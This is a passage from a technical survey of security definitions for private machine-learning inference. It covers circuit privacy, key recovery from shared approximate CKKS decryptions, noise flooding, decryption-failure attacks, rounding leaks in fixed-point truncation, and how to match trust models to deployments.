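Flooding hides only noise up to the expected limit B₁, and a malicious client can exceed that limit. Suppose the scheme multiplies messages by a million, and the computation's noise is normally at most 10. The laboratory floods its replies with noise of up to 10,000. A malicious hospital encrypts zero with an error of 100,000. Multiplying by a weight of 3 turns this error into 300,000, and the flooding changes it by at most 10,000, so the hospital can still recover the 3. The laboratory's mask doesn't hide the error because it adds only multiples of a million.

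The hospital can also tamper with its public key, which the laboratory uses to create the fresh encryption of zero. In CKKS, the laboratory creates this encryption by multiplying the public key by a random polynomial and adding small errors. If both parts of the key are zero, the result contains only the errors and doesn't hide the first entry of the reply. The laboratory could easily reject a key of zeros, but other defects are harder to detect.

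Döttling and Dujmovic (2022), in *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*, describe a stronger definition that covers such clients. It requires an extractor Ext that finds an input x\* in any key pk\* and ciphertext c\*, however malformed, and a simulator Sim that needs only the result for that input:

Eval(pk\*, C, c\*) ≈ Sim(pk\*, c\*, C(x\*)), where x\* = Ext(pk\*, c\*)

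Here ≈ means negligible statistical distance. The hospital learns no more than the score for one input, whatever it sends. The extractor may have unlimited computing power, since it exists only in the proof and has to break the encryption to find x\*.

Döttling and Dujmovic meet this definition without checking the client's ciphertexts. Suppose the server has two messages and the client may learn only the one selected by an encrypted bit. The server draws two long random strings and computes an encryption of the string that matches the bit. It then compresses this ciphertext until it is too short to contain both strings. Even a client that sent a malformed ciphertext can't recover both, so the server can protect each message with a key derived from the corresponding string. Garbled circuits, which give the client one of two keys for each input bit, extend the method to arbitrary functions.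 Decompressing the ciphertext requires a computationally intensive bootstrapping step, and the paper presents a theoretical construction, not a system for neural networks.

An earlier design, published by Ostrovsky, Paskin and Paskin in 2014, uses conditional disclosure of secrets, the technique MUSE later applied to shares. If the client's ciphertext is malformed, the reply doesn't depend on the server's function. Döttling and Dujmovic say this design has inherently high overhead.

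The more direct approach is to require zero-knowledge proofs that the keys and ciphertexts are well formed. De Castro and colleagues use such proofs in the malicious version of their linear protocol, which needs 2.7 times less communication than earlier work. The forum post *Proving BFV input-ciphertext validity in Noir/UltraHonk (ZKPoK for fhEVM-style inputs)* reports about 0.9 seconds to prove that a BFV ciphertext with 1,024 coefficients is valid. The proof limits the size of each error, so the hospital couldn't submit its error of 100,000. But the flooded version of Gazelle would need polynomials eight times as long, and a proof about the ciphertext doesn't show that the public key is sound. Hwang's 2025 work includes what it calls the first concrete proof system for TFHE public keys.

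## Key leakage when approximate decryptions are shared

Circuit privacy protects the laboratory from the hospital, which holds the decryption key, but ciphertext noise can also harm the hospital. If the hospital decrypts a CKKS reply and shows someone the result, the noise in that result can reveal the key and thereby expose every patient file encrypted under it.

The two problems need separate defences. Noise that the laboratory adds to hide its weights doesn't protect the hospital's key from the laboratory, which knows the noise and can subtract it. Noise that the hospital adds after decrypting comes too late to hide the weights from the hospital.

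### Finding the key from one result

CKKS skips the toy scheme's final rounding, so the noise stays in the answer as a small error. Suppose the key is 37 again and the laboratory returns (11, 709), an encryption of 3 with noise of 2. The hospital subtracts 11·37 = 407 from 709 to get 302, then divides by 100 to get 3.02. An exact scheme would round this to 3, but CKKS returns it unrounded.

If the hospital publishes 3.02, the laboratory can recover the key. It subtracts 302 from 709 to get 407, which it knows is 11 times the key, and divides by 11 to get 37. It doesn't need to know that the correct answer was 3. If the hospital had published 3, the laboratory would only know that 409 is 11 times the key plus some unknown noise.

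Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that the attack works on real CKKS, where the key is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. One ciphertext supplies as many equations as the key has coefficients, so a single shared result can be enough to recover the key. If the modulus is a power of two, the equations may have several solutions, so the attacker may need more ciphertexts. The attacker must also convert the shared decimals back into the scheme's whole numbers, which works if the rounding errors stay below one half.

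They attacked five libraries: HEAAN, RNS-HEAAN, PALISADE, Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. The main tests computed the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers and evaluated polynomial approximations of the exponential and logistic functions, with parameters meant to provide well over 256 bits of security. In most settings, the attack found the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between several seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating keys and computing on ciphertexts.

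The attack failed when very large numbers lost precision in the conversion. Li and Micciancio described a slower attack for those cases but did not implement it. More accurate software was easier to attack. The attack failed more often against RNS-HEAAN because that library made a small rounding error during decryption, and the success rate rose sharply once Li and Micciancio corrected the error.

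### Why IND-CPA misses a passive attack

The laboratory in this example follows the protocol and only reads what the hospital publishes. CKKS still satisfies IND-CPA, which never shows the attacker a decrypted result. Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger one, IND-CPA-D, in the form of a game:

1. A challenger generates the keys, gives the attacker the public ones and secretly picks a bit b, which is 0 or 1.
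2. For an encryption request, the attacker submits two messages, m₀ and m₁, and receives an encryption of m_b. The challenger records both messages with the ciphertext.
3. For an evaluation request, the attacker chooses a function g and some of the recorded ciphertexts. The challenger computes g on them homomorphically and returns the new ciphertext. It also records what g gives for the first messages and for the second messages.
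4. For a decryption request, the attacker chooses a recorded ciphertext. The challenger decrypts it only if its two recorded messages are equal.
5. After any number of requests in any order, the attacker guesses b.

A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess b noticeably better than chance. Suppose the attacker submits the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 3) and asks for the sum of the two ciphertexts. The sum is 5 whether b is 0 or 1, so the challenger will decrypt it. The challenger won't decrypt either of the original ciphertexts, because the result would reveal b.

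With an exact scheme, the attacker already knows that the answer is 5, so seeing the decryption doesn't help. Li and Micciancio prove that IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for exact schemes. With CKKS, the decryption may be 5.02, and the error gives the attacker equations for the key. The IND-CPA-D attacker is weaker than a CCA1 or CCA2 attacker because it can't submit ciphertexts it has made up or altered.

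Security can also depend on the number of decryptions. For any q of at least two, Li and Micciancio construct an artificial scheme that stays secure for q decryptions and fails completely at the next one. Designers therefore often state a limit on decryptions, after which the client must generate a new key.

### How much noise the client has to add

The hospital can defend itself with noise flooding, here by adding random noise to each result before sharing it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues, in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, proved that enough Gaussian noise makes CKKS IND-CPA-D secure. Their argument replaces the decrypted value plus noise with the correct answer plus noise, which the attacker could have generated itself. If the decryption error is at most t and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard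 measure of how different two distributions are, is at most

t² / (2σ²)

These divergences add up over repeated decryptions, so the noise has to grow with the square root of their number.

Li and colleagues also set separate security levels for the encryption and the flooding. The encryption needs about 128 bits of computational security, partly as a margin against faster computers. They argue that fewer bits can be enough for the flooding because it needs only statistical security, which holds even against unlimited computing power. The table gives their figures for the noise required, in bits beyond the existing error.

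| Statistical security | 1 decryption | 1,024 decryptions | 32,768 decryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 73.79 | 78.79 | 81.29 |
| 64 bits | 41.79 | 46.79 | 49.29 |
| 32 bits | 25.79 | 30.79 | 33.29 |

The 64-bit row allows an ordinary distinguishing advantage of up to about 2⁻³², not 2⁻⁶⁴, because Li and colleagues square the attacker's usual advantage when they calculate bits of security.

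Each added bit of noise removes a bit of precision. If a library computes with 64-bit numbers and an application needs 32 correct bits, the CKKS error and the flooding noise must fit in the other 32. That allows at most about 32 bits of statistical security, which Li and colleagues consider too low for most applications. Some machine learning applications need only 8 or 16 bits of precision, which allows roughly 80 or 64 bits of security. With 128-bit arithmetic, even the application that needs 32 correct bits can use the conservative setting.

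Li and colleagues prove that about κ/2 bits of flooding noise suffice for κ bits of security in the ordinary sense, and that at least about κ/4 are necessary. Their lower bound relies on multiplication producing more error when the numbers are larger. For example, x² − y is 0 for both (0, 0) and (100, 10,000), but the second result has a larger error. If the flooding noise is too small to hide the difference, the attacker can tell which inputs the challenger encrypted.

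To add less noise, PALISADE measured the error in each ciphertext and scaled the flooding to match. This revealed the same information to the attacker, because noisier results received more flooding. In one test of x² − y, the largest error in the published result averaged 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ when the inputs were zeros and 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ for the other inputs.

### Noise estimates that assume average inputs

The proof requires t to be a worst-case bound that covers every input and computation the attacker may choose. Average-case estimates are smaller and preserve more precision. They assume, for example, that the errors in different ciphertexts are independent, in which case adding a million ciphertexts makes the noise only about a thousand times larger.

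In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues break this assumption by adding a ciphertext to itself. Suppose an encryption of zero has a noise of 2. The sum of a million copies has a noise of 2,000,000, but the average-case estimate is 2,000. If the client adds flooding noise with a standard deviation 100 times the estimate, the standard deviation is 200,000. The attacker divides the published result by a million and gets 2, give or take 0.2. The attacker then rounds this to 2, subtracts the noise from the original ciphertext and solves for the key.

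The attacker can sum slightly more than a million copies of the ciphertext with only 20 additions, by doubling it each time. Guo and colleagues used 2⁵⁷ copies against OpenFHE, PALISADE's successor. They recovered the key in all 100 trials, each from a single shared decryption. Preparing the ciphertext took about 2.7 seconds, and computing the key took about a minute. For each bit added to the statistical security level, the attacker only has to double the ciphertext once more.

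They also defeated Li and Micciancio's suggested defence against averaging, in which the client derives the noise from the ciphertext so that repeated requests for the same decryption get the same answer. An attacker can instead ask for decryptions of twice the ciphertext, three times the ciphertext and so on, then divide each answer by the multiplier. The added noise differs each time, so it averages out. Against HElib's worst-case estimates, the attack takes millions of decryptions, so limiting their number still helps.

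### Exact schemes that sometimes fail

An early statement on OpenFHE's website, *Making CKKS More Secure*, said that IND-CPA was still sufficient for exact schemes. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) showed why this was wrong in practice. The proof that IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for exact schemes assumes that decryption almost never fails, but in most libraries it failed often enough to exploit. *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Stehlé, 2024) gives typical failure probabilities of 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻⁵⁰.

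In the toy scheme, decryption fails when the noise reaches 50. Suppose the attacker has an encryption of zero with unknown noise. Multiplying the ciphertext by 24 gives a result that still decrypts to 0, but multiplying it by 25 gives a result that decrypts to 1. The noise is therefore at least 50/25 = 2 and less than 50/24 ≈ 2.08, so it is 2. The game permits all these requests because any multiple of zero is still zero.

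In *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues carried out this attack on several libraries. A failed decryption reveals the size of the noise but not always its sign, so they add multiples of two ciphertexts to see whether the noises reinforce or cancel. With enough noises of the same sign, they can solve for two candidate keys and test both.

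| Library | Schemes attacked | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | BFV, BGV | 52 seconds to 3 minutes |
| OpenFHE | BFV, BGV | 18 to 76 minutes |
| Lattigo | BFV | 46 seconds to 52 minutes |
| TFHElib | TFHE | under half a second |
| HElib | BGV | attack failed |

The attacks failed against HElib because it tracks an upper bound on the noise and does not decrypt when the bound gets too high. The attacks on the other libraries needed many decryptions, for example about 660,000 for one version of SEAL.

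Stehlé describes a faster attack on OpenFHE's BFV scheme, in which the attacker doubles an encryption of zero 44 times. The estimated chance of decryption failure was about 2⁻²²⁷, but decryption failed and revealed the key. OpenFHE's estimate assumed that noise grows in proportion to the number of additions, but each doubling also doubles the noise. An attack on TFHE-rs, a newer TFHE library, remains impractical at the library's default settings. The attack needed only 256 decryption failures in simulations, but finding them would take about 65,000 years on one processor.

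CKKS can also fail outright, because its bootstrapping uses a polynomial that is accurate only within a certain range and gives meaningless output outside it. Stehlé estimates the probability of this in OpenFHE at between 2⁻⁵⁷ and 2⁻²². Each failure leaks information about the key to the attacker, which is a concern for encrypted language models because they bootstrap often.

Designers can prevent these attacks by making failures extremely unlikely, which requires larger parameters. Checri and colleagues estimate that this makes BFV multiplication 35% slower for a computation with four successive multiplications, and up to about four times slower for deeper ones. For TFHE, reducing the failure probability from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ increases bootstrapping time from 40 to 60 milliseconds.

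### Restricting the attacker to one application

Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) object that IND-CPA-D often requires impractically large parameters because it ignores what the application computes. They propose application-aware security, in which the developer specifies the application's computations and chooses parameters for them, and the attacker must stay within that specification. For example, a hospital that computes only readmission scores doesn't need parameters that protect against an attacker who doubles a ciphertext 57 times.

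They also say that Guo and colleagues misused OpenFHE by estimating the noise for one circuit and running another. Guo and colleagues write that in one experiment they deliberately used the same function, a sum of ciphertexts, for both steps. The two sides seem to disagree about whether adding copies of one ciphertext counts as the same computation as adding independent ones. Both accept that the attack is legitimate in the general IND-CPA-D game.

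Application-aware security is a reasonable guarantee if someone enforces the specification. But in private inference, the server runs the computation, and the client usually can't see which circuit it ran. Guo and colleagues add that a client may not know the function if the server keeps it secret. Even a well-meaning developer could change the network and forget to update the noise estimate.

Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues address the same problem with a related definition in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*. They assume that inputs are independent, circuits are run honestly, and the attacker only reads a party's records afterwards. They suggest enforcing this with proofs of correct computation or protected hardware. Under these assumptions, average-case estimates are accurate, and the client can add far less noise.

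Bergamaschi and colleagues then estimate how much easier each shared result makes it to find the key. Earlier methods needed about a week on a supercomputer to analyze 16 decryptions at a toy size of 256 coefficients, so the team derived formulas that work for real schemes with up to 131,072 coefficients. At the lowest noise level they study, the flooding noise is as large as the existing noise and reduces precision by one bit. Developers can use these estimates to decide how often to change keys. Losing 10 or 15 bits of security may be acceptable if the scheme starts with 256.

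Their circuits don't match ordinary neural networks well because they add the results of separate parts that share no inputs, whereas the neurons in a network layer usually all take the same inputs. The estimates would need checking before a developer applied them to inference.

### Less noise and a machine-checked proof

Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, reduces the added noise while keeping a security proof. CKKS servers regularly rescale ciphertexts after multiplications, and the rounding in this step often produces most of the final noise, which amounts to a linear hint about the key. Ogilvie shows that finding the key from such hints remains hard if a little noise is added. In many practical settings, losing as little as two more bits of precision restores strong protection. The method of adding noise doesn't depend on the number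 of decryptions.

The two-bit figure is for security against passive key recovery, which is a weaker guarantee than IND-CPA-D. An attacker who can't find the key might still learn something about the encrypted messages.

Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, used the proof assistant Rocq to check the original flooding argument. If results have n coordinates and the noise is γ times the error bound, q decryptions increase the attacker's chance of winning by at most

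√(qn) / (2γ)

beyond its chance against the encryption alone. A simpler argument that adds the distances for each decryption gives q√n / (2γ). For a million decryptions, the better bound allows noise a thousand times smaller, which saves about ten bits of precision.

The checked theorem assumes that every decryption error stays within its bound. Lee and colleagues have not verified a CKKS implementation or any particular parameters, so their proof would not have caught OpenFHE's mistake with repeated doubling.

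### When private inference needs the stronger definition

IND-CPA is enough against a semi-honest server if only the client decrypts and it never shares the results, because the server then sees only ciphertexts and public keys. The encrypted Llama 3 8B from Fan and colleagues fits this case, provided the client keeps the decrypted scores to itself.

A client may have good reasons to share approximate decryptions. For example, a hospital might publish predictions in a study or send scores back to the laboratory to help improve the model. If several hospitals encrypt under a common key, one of them could use a shared result to find the key and read the others' patient files.

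Publishing only a label or a rounded score reveals much less, but it can still leak some information. If the exact score is 2.50, noise of 0.02 makes it round to 3 and noise of −0.01 makes it round to 2, so the published number reveals the sign of the noise. Rounding is a reliable defence only if the parameters make such cases extremely rare.

A client can reveal information about its decryptions through its behaviour alone. Stehlé points out that several of the attacks on exact schemes require only knowing whether decryption failed, which a client reveals by asking the server to redo a computation that gave a strange result. The server in these attacks computes honestly on genuine ciphertexts, unlike one that sends made-up replies. A client that decrypts an encrypted flag every 64 tokens and answers "continue" or "stop" also shares one decrypted bit each time.

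In threshold encryption, each party holds only a share of the key, so the parties must exchange partial decryptions to decrypt a ciphertext. Suppose two hospitals split the key 37 into 20 and 17. To decrypt the ciphertext (11, 709), the first contributes 11·20 = 220 and the second contributes 11·17 = 187. Subtracting both from 709 gives 302. But each hospital can recover the other's share of the key by dividing the other's contribution by 11, so both must add noise to their contributions before revealing them.

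Every party that sees the results is a potential IND-CPA-D attacker, so adding a little noise is not enough to protect the key. Checri and colleagues attacked Lattigo's threshold version of BFV with five parties and the library's default noise, and recovered the joint key in about 18 minutes. Larger noise of around 2³⁰, which Lattigo's examples suggested, only slowed the attack. The added noise has to scale with both the security level and the noise already in the ciphertext.

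The same risk applies when a laboratory rents a cloud server and decrypts scores jointly with the hospital. If the laboratory adds too little noise to its part of the decryption, the hospital could recover the laboratory's key and decrypt the weights.

BFV can round this noise away if its modulus is large enough. Checri and colleagues found that, with five parties, the larger parameters made multiplication 1.1 to 4.3 times slower. CKKS leaves the noise in the answer, and they warn that at 128-bit security the noise would make results computed on 64-bit data unusable.

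## Protocols that compute the model only approximately

Private protocols rarely compute exactly the network that the laboratory trained, because they use fixed-point numbers and polynomial approximations. The hospital may get 11.02 where the original network gives 11. The security definition must specify whether the trusted party returns the original network's output or the approximate one.

In FESC, the trusted party returns the approximate answer, because the security theorem would otherwise be false. But the error in an approximate answer, such as an extra 0.02, might contain secret information.

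### Accurate answers that leak

*Secure Multiparty Computation of Approximations* (Feigenbaum, Ishai and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of such a leak. An approximation to a function with whole-number values sets the last bit of each value to 0 if one party's input is even and to 1 if it is odd. The result is never off by more than one, but it reveals whether that party's input is even or odd, which the exact value might not. Similarly, 11.02 could be the exact score plus a hundredth of the laboratory's first weight, 2. A protocol could compute this number with perfect security and still reveal the weight to the hospital.

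Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore require functional privacy. Let f be the exact function and f̂ the approximation. Then f̂ is functionally private with respect to f if there is an efficient algorithm S such that, for every input x,

S(f(x)) ≈ f̂(x)

where ≈ again means "indistinguishable". S has to produce the approximate answer from the exact one alone, so the approximation can't reveal anything more. For private inference, x stands for both parties' secrets, the patient's file and the weights. (The hospital already knows its own file, so one could reasonably give S that too.)

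Rounding the answer doesn't guarantee functional privacy. Suppose two models both give an exact score of 2.5, but their approximations give 2.49 and 2.51. Rounding turns these into 2 and 3, which makes the difference larger.

Random noise can hide the approximation error if the noise is far larger than the error, as with the noise that protects a CKKS key. The noise would have to reach about 80 billion to hide an error as large as FESC's 0.072 in a score to within a statistical distance of 2⁻⁴⁰. Noise that large would make the score useless, so the protocol would first have to compute the score far more precisely, which is possible for an ordinary network but slows down the cryptography.

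### Treating the approximation as the model

Most protocol designers make the same choice as in FESC, often for individual steps as well. In *UTrace* (2024), a system for tracing poisoned training data, the trusted party multiplies two numbers and truncates the result by dropping its low bits. The trusted party in *NOMAI* (2026), a protocol for joint training, also truncates.

If a protocol is proven secure for the approximate model, its messages reveal nothing beyond the approximate answer. Functional privacy is the further guarantee that the approximate answer reveals nothing beyond the exact one. A provider needs both to promise that private inference exposes no more than the original model's scores would.

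Ordinary fixed-point arithmetic can violate functional privacy. Suppose one single-neuron model multiplies its input by 0.5, applies ReLU and multiplies by 2, while another uses 1 for both weights. In exact arithmetic, both give the same output for every input. But if the protocol rounds down to a whole number after each multiplication, an input of 5 gives 2·2 = 4 in the first model and 5 in the second. The hospital can then tell the models apart, which it could not do from any number of exact outputs.

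This particular leak does little harm, since either set of weights gives a working copy of the model. Larger approximation errors might reveal something more useful, depending on the network, and a proof for the approximate functionality doesn't rule that out.

### Truncating shares locally

Fixed-point arithmetic needs truncation after multiplications. Suppose numbers have four binary digits after the point, so 0.625 is stored as 10 and 0.25 as 4, each 16 times its value. The product of the stored numbers is 40, which is 256 times the true product instead of 16 times. To restore the scale, the parties divide by 16 by dropping the last four bits. The exact result is 2.5, so either 2 or 3 would be acceptable.

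SecureML, an early two-party system, uses the same shortcut as MP-SPDZ: each party truncates its own share, and the second party negates its share before and after. With a modulus of 256, the outcome depends on how the parties happened to split the 40:

| First share | Second share | First party's result | Second party's result | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 196 | 6 | 253 | 3 |
| 104 | 192 | 6 | 252 | 2 |
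| 10 | 30 | 0 | 242 | 242 |

The first two splits give acceptable answers that differ by one unit. The third gives 242, which stands for −14. The method treats the second share as a negative number, so for a positive secret it works only if the two shares wrap around when added. They don't wrap if the first share is between 0 and 39, which happens 16% of the time.

The large error is rarer when the modulus is much larger than the secret. In *Curl*, Santos, Mouris and colleagues calculate that it occurs about once in 2¹⁶ truncations with 48-bit products and a 64-bit modulus. GPT-2 needs at least 2²⁰ truncations, so they expected about 16 large errors per run. When they ran that many truncations in CrypTen, which also truncates shares locally, they found 15.83 large errors on average.

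When there is no large error, the first share determines the rounding. Dividing 40 by 16 leaves a remainder of 8, so the result is 3 if the first share leaves a remainder below 8 and 2 otherwise. A first share of 100 leaves 4, which gives 3. The first party knows its own share's remainder, and this is the cutoff above which the secret's remainder is rounded up.

### The objection to probabilistic truncation

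Lin and colleagues' MPCGuard found this kind of leak in MP-SPDZ. In 2023, Li, Duan and colleagues showed in *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* that such leaks affect many probabilistic truncation protocols, even if every party is semi-honest.

In one truncation protocol, the parties hold shares of a random number r and of r with its last four bits dropped. They reveal x + r to one party, drop the last four bits of the sum, and subtract the truncated r. For x = 40 and r = 60, that party sees 100, and the result is 6 − 3 = 3. For x = 40 and r = 64, it sees 104, and the result is 6 − 4 = 2. The random number that hides x therefore also determines whether x/16 = 2.5 is rounded up or down.

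The standard trusted party rounds 40 up with probability 8/16, using a coin flip that nobody sees, and hands out fresh shares of the result. In a real run, the output is always 3 when the view contains 100. As in the earlier coin-flip example, no simulator can match the output more than half the time, so the proof fails.

Li and colleagues concluded that designers have to use exact truncation, which always rounds down. Exact truncation increases the number of AND gates from 1.2 billion to 4.3 billion for ResNet-50, and from 0.6 billion to 1.0 billion for SqueezeNet.

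Orca is a system that runs private inference on graphics chips. According to Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, in *SoK*, its developers responded to the objection differently, with a probabilistic truncation that doesn't reuse the randomness in the input's shares. The rounding can then be as unpredictable to each party as the standard definition requires.

### A trusted party that reveals the cutoff

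Santos and colleagues kept a protocol designed by Escudero and others but changed the functionality. Their trusted party picks a random cutoff s, in this example from 0 to 15, and gives it to the adversary. It rounds up if the secret's remainder is greater than s, and down otherwise. With s = 4, it rounds 40/16 up to 3, and with s = 8, it rounds 40/16 down to 2. The simulator also receives the cutoff, so it can produce a view that matches the output. Santos and colleagues prove the protocol secure against semi-honest parties when it runs on its own. They say that several other protocols also satisfy the new definition, after adjustments for large errors.

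They also argue that revealing the cutoff makes no real difference. Probabilistic rounding already reveals the secret's low digits to anyone who sees enough results, since a number that rounds up half the time must have a remainder of about 8. Suppose an observer wants to tell apart two secrets whose remainders differ by a fraction δ of the full range. After i truncations, Santos and colleagues give the statistical distance as

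1 − (1 − δ)ⁱ

whether or not the observer sees the cutoffs.

This formula is correct if the observer sees the cutoffs, but otherwise it is generally only an upper bound when i is two or more. For example, remainders of 8 and 9 give δ = 1/16, and after 16 truncations the distance is 64% with the cutoffs and only about 20% without them. An observer who sees the cutoffs can tell the two remainders apart as soon as a cutoff of 8 occurs, whereas one who doesn't has to compare two similar frequencies. The two definitions are therefore not equivalent for repeated queries.

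The difference matters only if someone sees results that depend on the rounding. Inside a neural network, the truncated numbers normally stay secret-shared, and a random cutoff by itself reveals nothing about the secret. But a client that takes part in the computation also sees the final score. If it repeats a query, it knows many of the cutoffs behind each score, which could help it recover digits that the rounding would otherwise obscure.

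So Santos and colleagues redefined security instead of showing that the old protocols met the old definition. Their definition is still useful because it specifies exactly what leaks, and that leak is probably harmless when nobody sees the intermediate results. A designer who uses it must include the cutoffs in the leakage of the whole network and check that they remain harmless alongside the score. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues overstate the result when they summarize it as showing that all earlier schemes "can, in fact, be proven secure".

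In *MaSTer*, Zbudila, Pohle and colleagues also adapt the functionality to the protocol. Their trusted party calculates the rounding error from the random numbers in the servers' shares. They acknowledge that this makes the ideal behaviour harder to describe. It also makes the theorem harder to interpret, since a reader needs to understand the protocol's sharing scheme to know what the trusted party does.

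### Accuracy and badly chosen precision

The small rounding errors in dispute hardly affect accuracy. In 2025, Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues compared truncation methods on VGG-16, using 32-bit numbers with five binary digits after the point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.74% for the unencrypted model, 80.86% with exact truncation, and 81.05% with probabilistic rounding without large errors. Truncating shares locally reduced accuracy to 18.36% because it introduces large errors.

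Local truncation can match the original accuracy with 64-bit numbers, but the larger numbers slow down the rest of the computation. With three semi-honest servers, VGG-16 on the larger images of ImageNet took 19.3 seconds with 64-bit local truncation and 9.3 seconds with 32-bit exact truncation. Probabilistic rounding without large errors took 8.8 seconds, so exact truncation took only about 7% longer. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, however, exact truncation doubled the time compared with probabilistic rounding, from 5.7 to 11.9 seconds.

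Some published advice on precision was wrong because the test programs didn't generate proper random numbers. In the example with a modulus of 256, a program that always used 104 as the first share would always get 2, never 242. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report in *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* that many systems' recommended settings lead to extremely low accuracy, and they trace the problem mainly to this shortcut.

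Piranha, a GPU system, recommended 26 fractional bits for 64-bit numbers. A product close to 1 is then stored as about 2⁵², so local truncation causes a large error about once in 4,096 multiplications. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues cite later work that found randomness missing from Piranha's experiments and recommended 15 fractional bits instead. With 15 bits, the same product causes a large error about once in 17 billion multiplications.

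### Using truncation errors to change the answer

A malicious server can also exploit the tolerance for small errors. MaSTer is designed to withstand one malicious server out of three. Its servers truncate each number in two ways and compare the results. The results can differ by one unit even when every server is honest, so the check accepts that difference. A malicious server can therefore shift a result by one unit, or sometimes two, without detection. The functionality accounts for this by letting the adversary choose an error.

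Zbudila and colleagues added such errors to every truncation in a five-layer network that classifies heartbeats. The network's confidence scores changed by around 0.001 with 16 binary digits after the point, and by around 0.01 with 13 digits. These changes made no practical difference for that network, but the researchers didn't choose the errors to produce a particular wrong answer.

Zbudila, Abidin and Preneel (2025), who had all worked on MaSTer, then designed three attacks intended to cause misclassification. They report that the adversary's influence is negligible under realistic constraints, although some configurations and network architectures are more vulnerable. They conclude that MaSTer is robust in realistic settings. Their code, described in Ecosyste.ms' *MaSTer Attack*, covers digit images, CIFAR-10, and heartbeat, voice and obesity data.

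Precision could matter a great deal here. Suppose an output neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. A server that knows the signs of the weights could shift every input by one unit in its last binary digit to raise the total. With 16 binary digits after the point, the total would rise by about 0.0015, which would change the answer only if two categories were almost tied. With the five digits that were enough for VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10, it would rise by about 3, which could easily change the answer.

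## Which trust model fits which deployment

Every extra guarantee slows private inference down, so anyone deploying it has to decide which guarantees are worth the slowdown. The strongest definition may protect something that is already public and leave the real secret exposed, so it isn't always the best choice.

### Choosing a definition

Six questions settle most of the choice:

1. What has to stay secret? The candidates are the input, the output, the weights and the architecture. Anything that anyone can download drops off the list.
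2. Whose machines or software handle each secret? Cohere's *Security Model* counts four parties besides the client that could normally read a request: the supplier of the computers, the layer that serves the model, the model's provider and the operator of the service.
3. Who would profit from breaking the protocol, and would anyone notice? A party that could profit without being noticed should count as malicious.
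4. Who might pool what they see? The definition has to cover every group that could plausibly collude, come under one owner or receive the same court order.
5. What may be public? If the length of a reply hints at a diagnosis, it doesn't belong in the leakage function.
6. Who sees the outputs, and how many of them? Many outputs can reveal the weights, and sharing CKKS results calls for IND-CPA-D.

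The table gives the answers for five deployments.

| Scenario | Adversary | Suitable definition | Remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital querying a proprietary diagnostic model | Malicious hospital, semi-honest laboratory | Client-malicious security, plus circuit privacy for returned ciphertexts | Scores, architecture, number of queries |
| User running an open-weight model on a rented cloud | Malicious cloud | Input and output privacy with verified results, no weight privacy | Lengths, timing, network address |
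| Public chatbot with millions of anonymous clients | Malicious clients that pool their answers, semi-honest provider | Client-malicious security for many simultaneous sessions | Replies, lengths, account data |
| Two institutions combining data and model under contract | Each institution, semi-honest | Semi-honest security, with a shared key and IND-CPA-D if they decrypt jointly | The agreed results and what they imply |
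| Model owner using another firm's servers | Malicious server operator, possibly also a client | Weight privacy against the server and client together | Replies, model size, timing |

### A hospital and a proprietary diagnostic model

The laboratory knows who the hospital is, but it cannot detect whether the hospital, as the client, alters its shares. The laboratory therefore needs client-malicious security, or a design in which the client handles no intermediate values. The hospital may also want proof that the laboratory is using an accurate model. Conan provides this proof but assumes a semi-honest client, so two parties that distrust each other would have to use a slower general-purpose protocol with a cryptographic commitment added.

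A common mismatch is using these protections for a very simple model. If the score is a weighted sum of four biomarkers, the hospital can recover the weights from five ordinary queries under any protocol. The laboratory might as well license the weights to the hospital, which can then compute the scores on its own machines without sharing patient files.

### An open-weight model on a rented cloud

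When a user runs an open model on a rented cloud, only the prompts and replies are secret. People rent because large models need expensive hardware. Merbaum and colleagues cite an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for a cluster that can run Kimi K3, an open model. The cloud's owner could profit from reading prompts or from secretly running a smaller model, so the user needs both privacy and a way to check the results.

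The typical mistake is to hide weights that anyone can download. Maverick avoids the overhead of doing so, but its privacy mode needs a very fast connection.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) uses two servers, which may both be malicious but must not collude, so the user has to find two companies that can be trusted not to work together. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of the model's 140 GB. The client checks the results with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The servers do no more work than in ordinary inference, and the protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system that doesn't verify results.

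A single company can provide private inference using homomorphic encryption. Belfort, an encrypted computing company, released a preview called Bel-0 on November 30, 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts at 1.7 tokens per second and handles at most 513 tokens per request.

According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, all users of its public preview share one secret key, and the documentation gives the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext, including Belfort, can decrypt it, so IND-CPA gives these users no protection. De Poorter (2026) writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that only the user holds the key to read the answer, but this isn't true of the preview.

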